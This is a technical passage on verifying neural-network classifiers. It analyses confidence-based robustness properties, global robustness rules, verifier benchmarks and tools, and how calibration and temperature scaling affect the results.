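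The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. At small values of τ, the linear check rejects unaltered seed inputs over a wide range of confidences, so part of the improvement at larger values probably comes from the check becoming less strict. The same effect could explain why timeouts became slightly more common as τ increased. When a seed input itself fails the check, the verifier has a counterexample immediately. With a larger τ, more seed inputs pass, and the verifier then has to search the region around them. Afzal and colleagues offer a different explanation, that at a low threshold even slight changes in confidence count as violations. Both effects may contribute.

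### Are the digit networks really unsmooth?

The two digits whose seed confidences Afzal and colleagues publish are a 4 at 23.56% and a 7 at 23.18%. The network labels both correctly. Such low figures would normally suggest a network that is nearly guessing, but they are also what softmax gives for one-hot scores, meaning a score of 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the other nine:

100 · e / (e + 9) = 23.2%

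A network trained to output 1 for the right digit and 0 for the others would have scores like these. Its confidence would be about 23% even when its scores matched those targets exactly, because softmax depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order. The team may instead have applied softmax to a network that already ends in it, but then no confidence could be higher than 23.2%, so the 4's confidence of 23.56% counts against this explanation. Two published values aren't enough to prove that all the digits have one-hot scores, but the team's choice of 22 for τ1 suggests that many other seed confidences are also close to 23%.

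A seed input with one-hot scores has a lead of 1. The table compares this lead with the lead the linear check requires at each τ, and with the leads at which smoothness would actually fail if the other nine classes stayed tied.

| τ | Allowed confidence | Lead required by the linear check | Lead at which smoothness really fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.2–28.2% | above 0.69 and below −0.93 | 0.69 or less, 1.26 or more |
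| 10 | 13.2–33.2% | above 0.31 and below −0.70 | 0.31 or less, 1.50 or more |
| 25 | below 48.2% | below −0.07 | 2.13 or more |
| 40 | below 63.2% | below 0.54 | 2.74 or more |

The check rejects the unaltered digit at all four thresholds. At 5 and 10, no lead could meet both requirements. At 25, the lead would have to be negative, which is impossible for a seed input because its predicted class has the highest score. At 40, a positive lead could pass only if it were below 0.54. The true confidence drift of an unaltered digit is zero, so all four rejections are false alarms.

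If the digits have one-hot scores, all 90 cases should fail, and the published figure fits this. The only undecided case the paper shows for the digits and traffic signs is a "turn right ahead" sign. If there were no others, 134 of the 135 cases failed, or 99.3%.

Some of the digit cases may have real counterexamples. At a τ of 5, smoothness fails once the lead drops from 1 to 0.69, a much smaller drop than it takes to change the label. Real failures are less plausible at a τ of 25 or 40. A confidence of 23.2% can't fall by 25 points, so only a rise could violate the property, and the lead would have to more than double, rising by at least 1.13. For 63 of the 90 cases, the verifier proved that the label never changes, so the lead never falls by as much as 1. If the network is roughly linear near the digit, the lead can rise about as far as it can fall, so a large enough rise is unlikely in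 most of those cases.

The strong robustness results for digits may include false alarms too. Suppose an altered digit has scores of 0.9 for its original class, 0.3 for another and 0 for the rest. Its confidence is 20.8%, which satisfies a τ2 of 17 or 20. But the linear check would reject it in both cases, because its lead over the second class is 0.6 and the check requires 0.61 for a τ2 of 17 and 0.81 for a τ2 of 20.

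The published failures show that the digit networks are unsmooth only if somebody recalculated the confidence of each counterexample with exact softmax. Afzal and colleagues say that they observed no counterexamples with errors, but they say this just after describing the added layers and point to the proof that limits the error from those layers, so they may mean only that error. They did calculate exact confidences for the pictures they print. The paper does not link to their code, which might have settled the question for the digits. The three networks are public, however, and running them on the 15 digits would show whether the scores are close to 1 and 0.

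### What verifiers can do in 2026

αβ-CROWN is still the leading verifier. It won the 2025 competition ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, as Kaulen and colleagues report, and it won again in 2026. Marabou did not enter in either year, so a win over Marabou shows little about how αβ-CROWN compares with its current rivals.

The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 queries in 24 groups. Ladner and colleagues give these totals:

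| Verifier | Queries solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46% |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that tries one attack and then one simple kind of proof. Its result shows that almost half of the queries are now easy. Vibecheck's developers built it recently, in two months, with the AI programming tool Claude Code, and it performed almost as well as a verifier developed over years of research. The queries range from aircraft control to sentence classification, so the shares are not success rates for image classifiers.

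Image classifiers can still be hard to verify, even when they were trained to make proofs easier. Kaulen trained six such networks on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and gave αβ-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 standard robustness queries. It left 2,994 (5%) undecided. For a wide CIFAR-10 network with a radius of 2/255, the share was 14.3%. Strong robustness may be harder to prove, because the label must stay ahead by a set margin rather than by any amount.

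Very few of the competition's queries concern confidence. A set of 72 queries for a small object detector comes closest to strong robustness. On every altered image, at least one of the boxes the detector draws around objects must still identify the same object with a confidence score above a preset threshold. This threshold is a minimum like τ2, but the queries don't include the condition that τ1 places on the seed input.

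Building part of a property into the network, as Afzal and colleagues do, is common in the competition. The older query language had no sines or cosines, so the developers of a power-grid benchmark added layers that calculate how far a predicted solution breaks the physical limits. Softmax could be added in the same way, and PyRAT's developers list it among the functions their verifier supports. A counterexample to smoothness would then be an output for class t that is at least C + τ or at most C − τ. On an unaltered image, the calculated bounds would equal the exact confidence, apart from rounding, so a digit at 23.2% confidence would no longer fail. Running the 90 digit cases this way would show which of the reported failures are real.

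## Requiring the properties for all inputs at once

Every proof so far covers the region around one seed input, but a classifier in use receives inputs that nobody had when the verifier ran. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, point out that there are far too many regions to cover by checking more seed inputs. An ℓ∞ radius of 16/255 spans at most 33 of the 256 brightness values, so covering all possible CIFAR-10 pictures would take 8^3,072 regions, or about 10^2,774. Most of those pictures are meaningless noise, but a verifier can't skip them because nobody has a formal description of the meaningful ones.

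A high pass rate on test inputs is evidence about new inputs only if the new ones resemble the test inputs. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* that they often don't in malware and spam detection. The data change over time, and an attacker can look for unusual samples at which the property fails. Several groups have therefore studied global robustness, which requires a property to hold for all inputs.

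### Why standard robustness cannot hold everywhere

The obvious approach is to require standard robustness at every input:

for all x, x': if ‖x − x'‖ ≤ ε, then N̂(x) = N̂(x')

Only a classifier that gives every image the same label can satisfy this requirement at every input. Suppose a photograph of a horse fades gradually into one of a deer. No brightness value changes by more than 1 in total, so 16 equal steps, each within a radius of 16/255, are enough. Each image must have the same label as the one before it, so the deer is also labelled "horse". A smaller radius requires more steps but leads to the same result. A useful classifier has to change its label somewhere along the way, and the images on either side of that change violate the requirement.

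The argument assumes that the input space is connected, meaning that small steps lead from any input to any other. Unlike photographs, data about people often have gaps, because features such as gender come in separate categories. Athavale and colleagues (2024) describe fairness verifiers that let the label change only across these gaps.

### Limiting how far scores move

Katz and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting the scores instead of the label, as in their condition for a single seed input. For a whole input region D, the condition is

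for all x, x' in D: if ‖x − x'‖ ≤ ε, then |y_i(x) − y_i(x')| < β for every class i

If the scores are logits, the earlier tanh bound turns β into a limit on confidence drift at every input in D.

The fading photograph shows how such a limit restricts a network. Suppose that no class's confidence may change by τ points or more between images within 16/255 of each other. Any two images are at most 16 such steps apart, so a class's confidence must differ by less than 16τ points between them. If τ is 5, the difference must be less than 80 points, so a network that meets the limit cannot give "horse" 97% on one picture and 3% on another. Allowing that 94-point difference requires a τ of about 6 at this radius, or about 0.4 at a radius of 1/255.

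A probability estimate is easier to obtain than a proof. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) estimates how likely a class's score is to move by less than a set tolerance when an image of that class changes slightly at random. It samples images of the class, discards those the network misclassifies, estimates the probability around each remaining image and averages the results. It needs only the network's outputs, so it works on large networks.

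Levy and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with 797,788 parameters, using 100 images per class, an ε of 0.04 and a tolerance of 0.07. Testing each class took less than 21 minutes. The estimates ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes, although all the airplane images showed a single model of airliner. The team allowed an error of 5 percentage points, more than ten times the difference between the highest and lowest estimates, so the ranking of the classes is uncertain.

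The error margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality and depends on an assumption about how much the values vary. For the average of n independent values from a range of width w, the chance of an error of e or more is at most 2 · exp(−2ne²/w²). Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so w is 1. With n = 100 and e = 0.05, the formula gives 1.21, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Levy and colleagues reach a figure below 0.16% for every class by taking w from the spread of their sample. Their margin therefore holds only if unseen images vary about as little as the sampled ones. The estimates also describe random changes, which seldom produce the worst copy.

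### Rules that apply only to confident inputs

Another way to allow for boundaries is to require a stable label only where the network is confident. Chen and colleagues introduced an early version for classifiers that detect spam accounts, spam links and websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency. Attackers can change some features very easily, for example by renaming a mining site's hash function. The high-confidence property requires that any sample the classifier rates malicious with at least, say, 98% confidence stays malicious whatever values these features take. The features can still affect doubtful cases. A related property, stability, limits how far the score can move when such features change.

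These properties have no radius, because a low-cost feature can change to any value. The classifier can still give different labels to samples with different high-cost features, since changing low-cost features leaves the high-cost ones the same.

Chen and colleagues built the properties into training. Their classifier adds up scores from a set of rules instead of using a neural network. One rule adds −1.99 to a website's score if the site doesn't use WebAssembly, a format for fast code, and runs at most one background worker. A site with a total of 0 or more is classified as malicious. During training, a verifier searches for inputs on which the classifier violates a property, and training continues with the constraint that the classifier must satisfy the property on those inputs. This repeats until the verifier finds no more violations. A spam-account classifier trained with five such properties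 had a true positive rate 5.4% lower and a false positive rate 0.1% higher than an ordinary model trained without them.

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks and small changes. Their rule is one-sided, since only one of the two inputs has to be confident:

for all x, x': if ‖x − x'‖ ≤ ε and Conf(x, N̂(x)) > τ, then N̂(x') = N̂(x)

This is close to strong robustness at every input, with τ in place of τ1 and no equivalent of τ2, so the second input must keep the label but can have any confidence. The rule still limits confidence near a boundary, because an input within ε of a differently labelled one can have confidence at most τ.

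Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, consider the one-sided rule too strict for systems that reject doubtful answers. Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" with 95% confidence and a slightly altered copy "cat" with 60%. A system that rejects everything below 80% would never act on "cat", yet the one-sided rule with a τ of 80 counts the pair as a violation. Their two-sided rule applies only if both inputs are confident:

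for all x, x': if ‖x − x'‖ ≤ ε, Conf(x, N̂(x)) > τ and Conf(x', N̂(x')) > τ, then N̂(x') = N̂(x)

It resembles relaxed robustness, applied to every confident input.

The two rules give different results on a network with a single input number x and the logits x and 0. Its confidence exceeds 75% when x is above 1.10 or below −1.10. With τ = 75 and ε = 1.5, the two-sided rule holds because confident inputs with different labels are at least about 2.2 apart. The one-sided rule fails because the network gives 1.1 the first label with just over 75% confidence and gives −0.4, which is 1.5 away, the second label with 60% confidence.

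The two-sided rule keeps confident inputs of different classes more than ε apart, while the one-sided rule keeps them more than 2ε apart if the input space is a box, as it is for images. Under the one-sided rule, if two such inputs were 2ε apart or less, the point halfway between them would be within ε of both and would need both labels.

### Finding the smallest sufficient lead

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen calculate the confidence threshold instead of choosing it beforehand. They measure confidence by a class's lead, which is how far its logit is above the next highest, instead of by softmax. With ten classes, a lead of 2 can mean a softmax confidence anywhere from 45% to 88%. For each class, they look for the smallest δ such that no permitted change alters the label of an image whose lead is at least δ. The change can be a small ℓ∞ perturbation, a shift, a rotation, a change in brightness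 or contrast, or a patch over part of the image.

The required lead can be higher than any real image reaches. For a digit network with 100 neurons, trained to resist altered images, δ averaged 57–58% of the largest possible lead across pairs of classes at an ε of 0.05, and 80–81% at 0.1. The highest lead on any image in the dataset was about 73% of the maximum, so at the larger radius the guarantee typically doesn't cover even the image the network classifies most confidently.

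The required lead also depends on which wrong label is being ruled out. On another digit network, a lead above 2 was enough to prevent a black 5 × 5 square from changing the label from 5 to 4, but preventing a change from 5 to 0 required a lead of 13.

| Rule | Applies to | Requirement | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | any two close inputs | every score moves by less than β | confidence, through the logits |
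| Levy and colleagues | an image and a random close copy | the class's score probably moves by less than a tolerance | confidence, with a probability |
| Athavale and colleagues, one-sided | close inputs, one of them confident | same label | label |
| Athavale and colleagues, two-sided | close inputs, both confident | same label | label |
| Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen | an image with a large enough lead and its altered copies | same label | label |

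### Why τ1 must exceed τ2

Strong robustness requires a confident decision to stay confident. None of the three label rules requires this. If τ1 and τ2 are equal, strong robustness makes sense around a single seed input but not over a connected input space.

Suppose both thresholds are 90% and the network labels one photograph "horse" with 95% confidence. Its confidence in "horse" must then exceed 90% on every image within ε. Each of those images is also a confident input, so the same requirement applies to every image within ε of it. If ε is 16/255, 16 such steps can reach any image, including photographs of deer and an all-black picture. With equal thresholds, a network can therefore satisfy the property only if its confidence never reaches 90% or it is more than 90% confident in the same class on every image.

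If τ2 is lowered to 80%, the requirement no longer spreads from image to image. An image within ε of the horse can now have 85% confidence, which is below τ1, so it places no constraint on the images around it. The confidence still can't fall abruptly, because on any path out of the confident region, the last point with at least 90% and the next point with 80% or less must be more than ε apart. The network therefore needs a transition zone where its confidence lies between the two thresholds.

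The network with logits x and 0 shows how wide this zone can be. Its confidence is 90% at x = ln(9) ≈ 2.20 and 80% at x = ln(4) ≈ 1.39, so the network satisfies strong robustness at every input for any ε below 0.81. If τ2 rises from 80% to 89%, the limit on ε drops to 0.11. A larger radius therefore requires either a wider gap between the thresholds or a network whose confidence changes more gradually.

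### Comparing two copies of a network

When a rule covers all inputs, the verifier must handle two unknown inputs instead of one. Katz and colleagues use two copies of the network, give each its own input and require the inputs to be within ε of each other. The verifier then searches for a pair that breaks the rule. The one-sided rule of 2024 is checked with the same construction, using Marabou as the verifier and a separate query for each class.

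Two copies of the network contain twice as many ReLU units. Since each unit can be on or off, a network with n units has up to 2^n combinations, and two copies have up to 2^(2n). For 15 units, that is an increase from 32,768 to about 1.07 billion. The larger input region also makes verification harder. Close to one seed input, many units are always on or always off, so the verifier can ignore the other state. Over a wide region, few units stay fixed. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could check networks with several hundred nodes around one seed input, but only a few dozen nodes with two copies.

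Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen reduce the solver's work by using what the two copies have in common. If the change blackens one pixel, every first-layer neuron that doesn't receive that pixel has the same value in both copies, so the solver can treat the two neurons as one. They also start the solver from counterexamples found by an attack. Together these steps made the search 78.6 times faster. With three hours per query, the average gap between their upper and lower limits on δ was 1.9% of the largest possible lead, compared with 154.7% for Marabou.

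Another approach is to track the difference between the copies through the network. The 2026 paper by Athavale and colleagues uses a small example with inputs x_1 and x_2 between 0 and 1 and the output

ReLU(x_1 + x_2) + ReLU(x_1 − x_2)

Bounding each copy separately gives an output between 0 and 3, so these bounds allow the outputs to differ by as much as 3. If each input differs by at most 0.1 between the copies, then x_1 + x_2 and x_1 − x_2 each differ by at most 0.2. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the outputs differ by at most 0.4. The largest actual difference is 0.2.

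Differential zonotopes do this more precisely. A zonotope writes every value as a centre plus multiples of unknowns that range from −1 to 1. Values that share an unknown move together, which separate intervals can't express. The method carries three zonotopes through the network, one for each copy and one for their difference. For an input between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.1, they start as

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b

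x' = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c

x − x' = 0.05b − 0.05c

The shared unknown a moves both inputs across the range together, while b and c separate them by at most 0.1. These formulas describe exactly the permitted pairs. Linear layers transform all three zonotopes without error. A ReLU that could be on or off adds another unknown to cover the approximation error.

A linear program checks at the output whether the two copies can favour different classes, each with the lead that a confidence above τ requires. If they can't, the rule holds. If the answer is unclear, the method halves the range of one unknown and checks each half. Splitting the input region would be unsound, because it would miss pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the split.

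*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the limit on score changes. Its tool, SABRE, splits a hard problem by which copy has the larger value at the same neuron, whereas most verifiers split by whether one neuron is on or off. If the first copy's value is larger before the ReLU, the difference after it must lie between zero and the difference before it, a tighter bound than the unsplit problem allows. SABRE is sound but incomplete, and on 817 problems, including aircraft control, digits and traffic signs, it solved more cases and was faster than tools that split single neurons.

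### What the verifiers have proved

The first results for the one-sided rule came from small networks trained on data about people. For a credit-risk network, Athavale and colleagues found counterexamples to the rule at thresholds below 70% and proved that it held at thresholds above 75%. Networks for income, bar exams and reoffending satisfied the rule at every threshold above 50%, and each proof took at most 50 seconds.

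With two classes, the confidence is always at least 50%, so a threshold just above 50% exempts very few inputs. Such a result can still be less impressive than it sounds, because a network can pass easily if it gives almost every input the same label. The income network was right 77% of the time, and always predicting the lower income would be right about 75% of the time on that dataset.

According to the 2026 paper, the earlier method handled at most 15 ReLU units. The new tool, TwoSafe, handled networks with 500 units or with six layers of 50 units each. The table gives selected results with a two-hour limit. The networks classify particles at CERN (80 ReLU units), give collision-avoidance advice for ACAS Xu (300) and recognize human activities from 561 sensor readings (500).

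| Network | ε | τ | One-sided rule | Two-sided rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.001 | 80 | timeout | proved, 58 s |
| Particles | 0.001 | 90 | proved, 0.7 s | proved, 38 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 60 | timeout | proved, 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 70 | proved, 6,742 s | proved, 6,355 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s |
| Activities | 0.001 | 60 | proved, 1.4 s | proved, 11 s |
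| Activities | 0.01 | 60 | out of memory | counterexample, 11 s |
| Activities | 0.01 | 90 | timeout | proved, 11 s |
| Activities | 0.01 | 99 | proved, 2.5 s | proved, 7 s |

The counterexample for the activity network also answers the query that ran out of memory, because any pair that violates the two-sided rule violates the one-sided rule too. Higher thresholds are usually easier, since fewer inputs are confident enough for the rule to apply. For the two-sided rule on ACAS Xu, TwoSafe split the problem 168,798 times at a τ of 60 but 2,838 times at 99. The earlier method proved none of the cases in the table, because it timed out, ran out of memory or reported false counterexamples.

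The growth from 15 units to 500 applies to rules with a softmax threshold. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, who use the lead instead, handled a digit network with 2,077 neurons in 2024. The tests of TwoSafe don't include their tool. All these networks are much smaller than VGG-16, the largest network in the earlier tests around single photographs. The input changes are small as well. An ε of 0.01 is 0.5% of each sensor's range in the activity network, while a radius of 16/255 is 6.3% of the brightness range.

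A rule that applies only to confident inputs holds trivially if no input is confident, much as strong robustness holds trivially at a seed input where the network has low confidence. TwoSafe looks for confident inputs at the centres of the regions it checks. It found some for every network except ACAS Xu, where the proofs covered only part of the input range. The ACAS Xu proofs may therefore hold only because the network never reaches the required confidence in that part of the range.

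## How both properties relate to calibration

Strong robustness and smoothness restrict how a classifier's confidence changes around an input, while calibration concerns whether that confidence matches how often the classifier is right. Calibration neither implies the two properties nor follows from them, but all three depend on the scale of the logits. Dividing every logit by the same positive number can calibrate a classifier, and it can also change whether the classifier satisfies the two properties, even though the predicted labels stay the same.

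### An average and a worst case

Calibration is an average over many unaltered inputs, and measuring it requires their true labels. Strong robustness and smoothness do not depend on the true label, only on the worst altered copy of one input, so a single bad copy violates either property even though a few unstable images hardly affect the calibration average.

*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) describes how a slight shift in the probabilities near a boundary between two classes can change individual decisions without making the calibration error worse. For example, if ten predictions in a thousand go from 51% for the first class to 51% for the second, ten labels change, but the expected calibration error changes by at most one percentage point. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that adversarial training, which trains a network on altered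 inputs chosen to cause errors, reduces the worst-case loss around each input but does not explicitly require calibrated confidence there.

### Why neither implies the other

Suppose 80% of the photographs in a collection show horses, and a classifier labels every possible image "horse" with 99% confidence. Changing an image never affects the classifier's confidence, so it is smooth for every τ and strongly robust for every τ2 below 99. But it is right only 80% of the time, so its expected calibration error is 19 points. A classifier that uses several labels could also be smooth and strongly robust but poorly calibrated, as long as neither its label nor its confidence changes within ε of any photograph in the collection.

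The reverse case needs a classifier that is calibrated on its data but unstable just beside it. Take two classes, A and B, and inputs made of two numbers, a and b. In the data, a is 1 or −1 and b is always 0. When a is 1, the true class is A in 80% of cases, and when a is −1, it is B in 80% of cases. A small ReLU network can give class A this lead over class B:

ReLU(1.386a − 138.6|b|) − ReLU(−1.386a − 138.6|b|)

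When a is 1 and b is 0, the lead is 1.386, or ln(4), so the confidence in A is 80%. The confidence in B is likewise 80% when a is −1 and b is 0. The network is right in 80% of cases, so it is perfectly calibrated. If a and b can each change by up to 0.009, they can reach a = 0.991 and b = 0.009, where the lead is only 0.126. The label is still A, but the confidence drops to 53%. The network therefore satisfies standard robustness at this radius but fails smoothness for a τ of 10 and strong robustness for a τ1 of 75 and a τ2 of 60. Its calibration error does not reflect this sensitivity because b is always 0 in the data.

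Two variations complete the set of combinations.

| Classifier | Calibration error | Largest confidence drift |
|---|---|---|
| Always "horse", 99% | 19 points | 0 points |
| Always "horse", 80% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Two-number network | 0 points | 27 points |
| Same network, logits tripled | 18.5 points | 39 points |

### Temperature scaling

Dividing the tripled logits by 3 would restore the calibrated network in the third row. This correction is called temperature scaling, and the divisor T is the temperature. Guo and colleagues popularised it for neural networks in 2017, when they found that modern networks were often overconfident. They suggest this happens because a network that already classifies almost all its training images correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, the share of errors on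 test images fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got worse.

The user finds T after training, on labelled images that the network has not seen. The fitted T gives the lowest average loss on these images, where the loss for each image is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Guo and colleagues could find it in about ten steps. Applying the fitted T to a 110-layer network reduced the expected calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100, and from 4.6% to 0.83% on CIFAR-10.

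In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace temperature scaling to the statistician Cox, who used the idea in 1958 to test the calibration of two-class predictions. They prove that a higher temperature always makes a classifier's predictions more uncertain, and that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that preserves every label. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method, replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits. It can change labels, and it easily overfits when there are many classes. Guo and colleagues found that it raised the calibration error to 25.49% on the same CIFAR-100 network.

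Temperature scaling can also fail when it is fitted on too few images. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the network classifies all of these images correctly, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the fit pushes every confidence towards 100%. They suggest keeping T at 1 or above so that the correction can never make the network more confident.

### One photograph at seven temperatures

The three-class photograph from the beginning had logits of 4, 1 and 0 for horse, deer and ship, and its altered copy had 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9. The table shows the confidence in "horse" for both after the logits are divided by T. The verdicts apply only to this copy and use τ1 = 90, τ2 = 80 and τ = 10.

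| T | Original | Altered copy | Drift | Strong robustness | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100.0% | 98.0% | 2.0 | allowed | allowed |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 84.4% | 15.6 | allowed | violation |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 45.1% | 54.7 | violation | violation |
| 1 | 93.6% | 39.1% | 54.6 | violation | violation |
| 2 | 73.6% | 36.2% | 37.5 | trivially safe | violation |
| 5 | 50.0% | 34.5% | 15.6 | trivially safe | violation |
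| 20 | 37.3% | 33.6% | 3.7 | trivially safe | allowed |

The label is "horse" in every row, so the result for standard robustness is always the same. The drift is small at both ends of the table because the two confidences approach 100% at low temperatures and 33.3% at high ones. Even a small correction can change the result for strong robustness. A temperature of 1.2 lowers the confidence on the original photograph to 89.5%, just below τ1, which turns a violation into a trivial pass.

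Any classifier becomes smooth at a high enough temperature. Suppose no logit moves by more than r within the radius. Dividing the logits by T reduces this limit to r/T, so the earlier tanh bound limits the drift to 100 · tanh(r/(2T)) points. With T = 5r, the drift stays below 10 points. This bound holds even for a photograph that the slightest change turns from "horse" into "deer", because smoothness has no condition on the label. Strong robustness becomes trivial because every confidence approaches 100/m percent, which is below any sensible τ1.

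As T approaches zero, both properties become equivalent to standard robustness, with one exception. If "horse" leads on every copy within the radius, its confidence approaches 100% on all of them, so the drift approaches zero and the confidence rises above any τ2. If another class leads on some copy, the confidence in "horse" approaches zero there and 100% on the original, which violates both properties. The exception is a network where two classes tie exactly somewhere in the region but the label never changes.

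The linear conditions show the same thing. The check for strong robustness requires class t to lead every other class by more than δ. If the user divides the logits by T, the original logits must satisfy

y_t > y_i + T · δ for every other class i

As T approaches zero, the required lead disappears and the condition becomes the one for standard robustness.

### What temperature does to a certified radius

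Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, study networks with a limit L on how fast the logits can change. If the image moves by an ℓ2 distance of ε, the list of logits moves by at most L · ε. The lead of a class then falls by at most √2 · L · ε, so a correctly classified image with lead g keeps its label within a radius of

g / (√2 · L)

Temperature scaling divides the logits by T, which also divides both g and L by T, so the radius stays the same. It therefore can't make a label more robust.

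The same argument gives a radius within which the confidence stays above τ2, and this one does depend on the temperature. The original lead must stay above T · δ, so the radius is

(g − T · δ) / (√2 · L)

With three classes and a τ2 of 80, δ is 2.08. If the photograph has a lead of 3 and L is 1, its label is guaranteed not to change within a distance of 2.12. Its confidence is guaranteed to stay above 80% within 0.65 at a temperature of 1, and within 1.39 at a temperature of 0.5. Halving the temperature therefore more than doubles the confidence radius without any retraining of the network.

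Temperature can also distort attack-based measurements of label robustness. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), some networks seem to resist attacks only because their confidences are extreme. This is probably because many attacks follow small changes in confidence, which almost vanish when every confidence is close to 100%. When the attacker first fitted a temperature, the apparent robustness of the overconfident networks fell sharply, but the correction was less effective for underconfident networks. A sound proof of standard robustness avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on an attack.

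### Fixing the scale before verification

The thresholds τ, τ1 and τ2 therefore have a definite meaning only at a fixed temperature, and a result such as "smooth with a τ of 10" is incomplete without it. A comparison between two networks at the same thresholds may reflect the scale of their logits more than their stability. The digit networks with confidences near 23% and the traffic-sign networks at 100% are extreme examples. The confidence formula of Afzal and colleagues uses unscaled logits, which amounts to a temperature of 1 for every network.

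Fitting a temperature puts confidences on a reasonable common scale. A τ2 of 80 then refers to a confidence at which the network is right about 80% of the time on ordinary images, though this may not hold on altered images.

Using the fitted temperature requires no change to the verifier. In the networks that Afzal and colleagues consider, the last layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs Φ(x) by a table of weights W and adds a list of constants B. It has no ReLU or other activation function, so

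N(x) / T = (W / T) · Φ(x) + B / T

Dividing the last layer's weights and constants by the temperature T gives a network of the same size whose ordinary softmax confidences are the calibrated ones. Alternatively, the user can keep the network and multiply each δ in the query by T. With ten classes, a τ2 of 30 and a T of 1.5, this raises the required lead from 1.35 to 2.02. Either way, the user must recalculate the confidence C of each seed input, because C determines whether strong robustness applies and what the bounds for smoothness are.

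If the user verifies a network before fitting the temperature, the proofs of standard robustness remain valid, but those of strong robustness and smoothness may not. An overconfident network needs a temperature above 1, which lowers its confidences and makes more seed inputs trivially safe. Its pass rate for strong robustness can therefore rise after calibration, so reports of that rate should include the share of trivial passes.

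Calibration can also make the linear smoothness check less useful. With ten classes and a τ of 10, this check fails for every network at seed confidences from 13.3% to 86.7%. A photograph at 95% confidence is outside that range, but a temperature of 2 lowers its confidence to between 59.2% and 81.3%, depending on how the other nine classes share the remaining 5%. The check then fails even on the unaltered photograph. Checking smoothness therefore requires the tighter softmax bounds more often on a calibrated scale.

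### Easily attacked images

Although the properties are logically independent, they might still occur together in practice. Several groups have looked for such a link, but they measured whether an attack changes the predicted label, not how much it changes the confidence. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about strong robustness and smoothness.

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared images within the same network. They used one ordinary network each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with accuracies of 91.4%, 79.2% and 77.7%. For each test image, they searched for the smallest change, in ℓ2 distance, that changed the network's label. They then ranked the images by this distance and divided them into ten equal groups.

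Accuracy and confidence both rose from the most easily attacked group of images to the most resistant one, but confidence was higher than accuracy in every group. The gap was generally widest among the easily attacked images, while the calibration error of the most resistant ones was close to zero. On ImageNet, however, the least resistant group was fairly well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suspect this is because the larger training set reduced overfitting.

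When an attack changes the label, the original class is left with at most 50% confidence, so an easily attacked image that starts at 90% violates smoothness even at a small radius, for every τ up to 40. An easily attacked image can be smooth only if its confidence is already low, and the networks gave many of these images more confidence than their accuracy justified. This does not show that instability causes miscalibration, because images near a boundary are harder to classify, and overconfidence is greatest where a network is often wrong but still assigns high confidence.

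Qin and colleagues used the pattern to improve calibration. Label smoothing trains a network towards a target such as 90% for the correct class instead of 100%. Their version groups images by resistance and adjusts each group's target according to the gap between confidence and accuracy on held-out images with similar resistance. The table gives the expected calibration error on both CIFAR datasets for the network design they used for CIFAR-100 in the ranking experiment.

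| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49% | 6.11% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80% | 4.26% |
| Label smoothing | 1.07% | 2.76% |
| Label smoothing by resistance to attack | 0.64% | 2.27% |

The last method's advantage on CIFAR-100 is consistent with the idea that easily attacked images need a larger correction than others, which a single temperature can't provide. The method trains only on unaltered images, so its lower calibration error isn't evidence that its confidence is more stable.

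### Robust networks

Comparing whole networks gives less consistent results. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 existing networks trained to resist attacks with ordinary networks of the same designs. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the robust networks had an average calibration error of 0.19, compared with 0.67 for the ordinary ones. The robust networks were also less confident in their wrong predictions.

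The figure of 0.67 can't be an ordinary expected calibration error for accurate but overconfident networks. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so in each bin it can exceed the share of correct predictions by at most the share of errors. Averaged over the bins, overconfidence can therefore contribute no more than the network's overall error rate, which is usually below 10% for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Grabinski and colleagues give a general formula that includes a version using the largest gap in any bin, for which 0.67 would be plausible. The comparison is also weakened because some of the robust networks, but none of the ordinary ones, had extra training data. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that robust networks are consistently less overconfident but not always better calibrated on unaltered images.

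Chiron and colleagues found the opposite for adversarial training. They used different methods to train networks of similar design on CIFAR-10, then attacked them with input changes of up to 0.5 in ℓ2 distance. A network's average confidence equals its accuracy plus its signed calibration error, which is positive when the network is overconfident.

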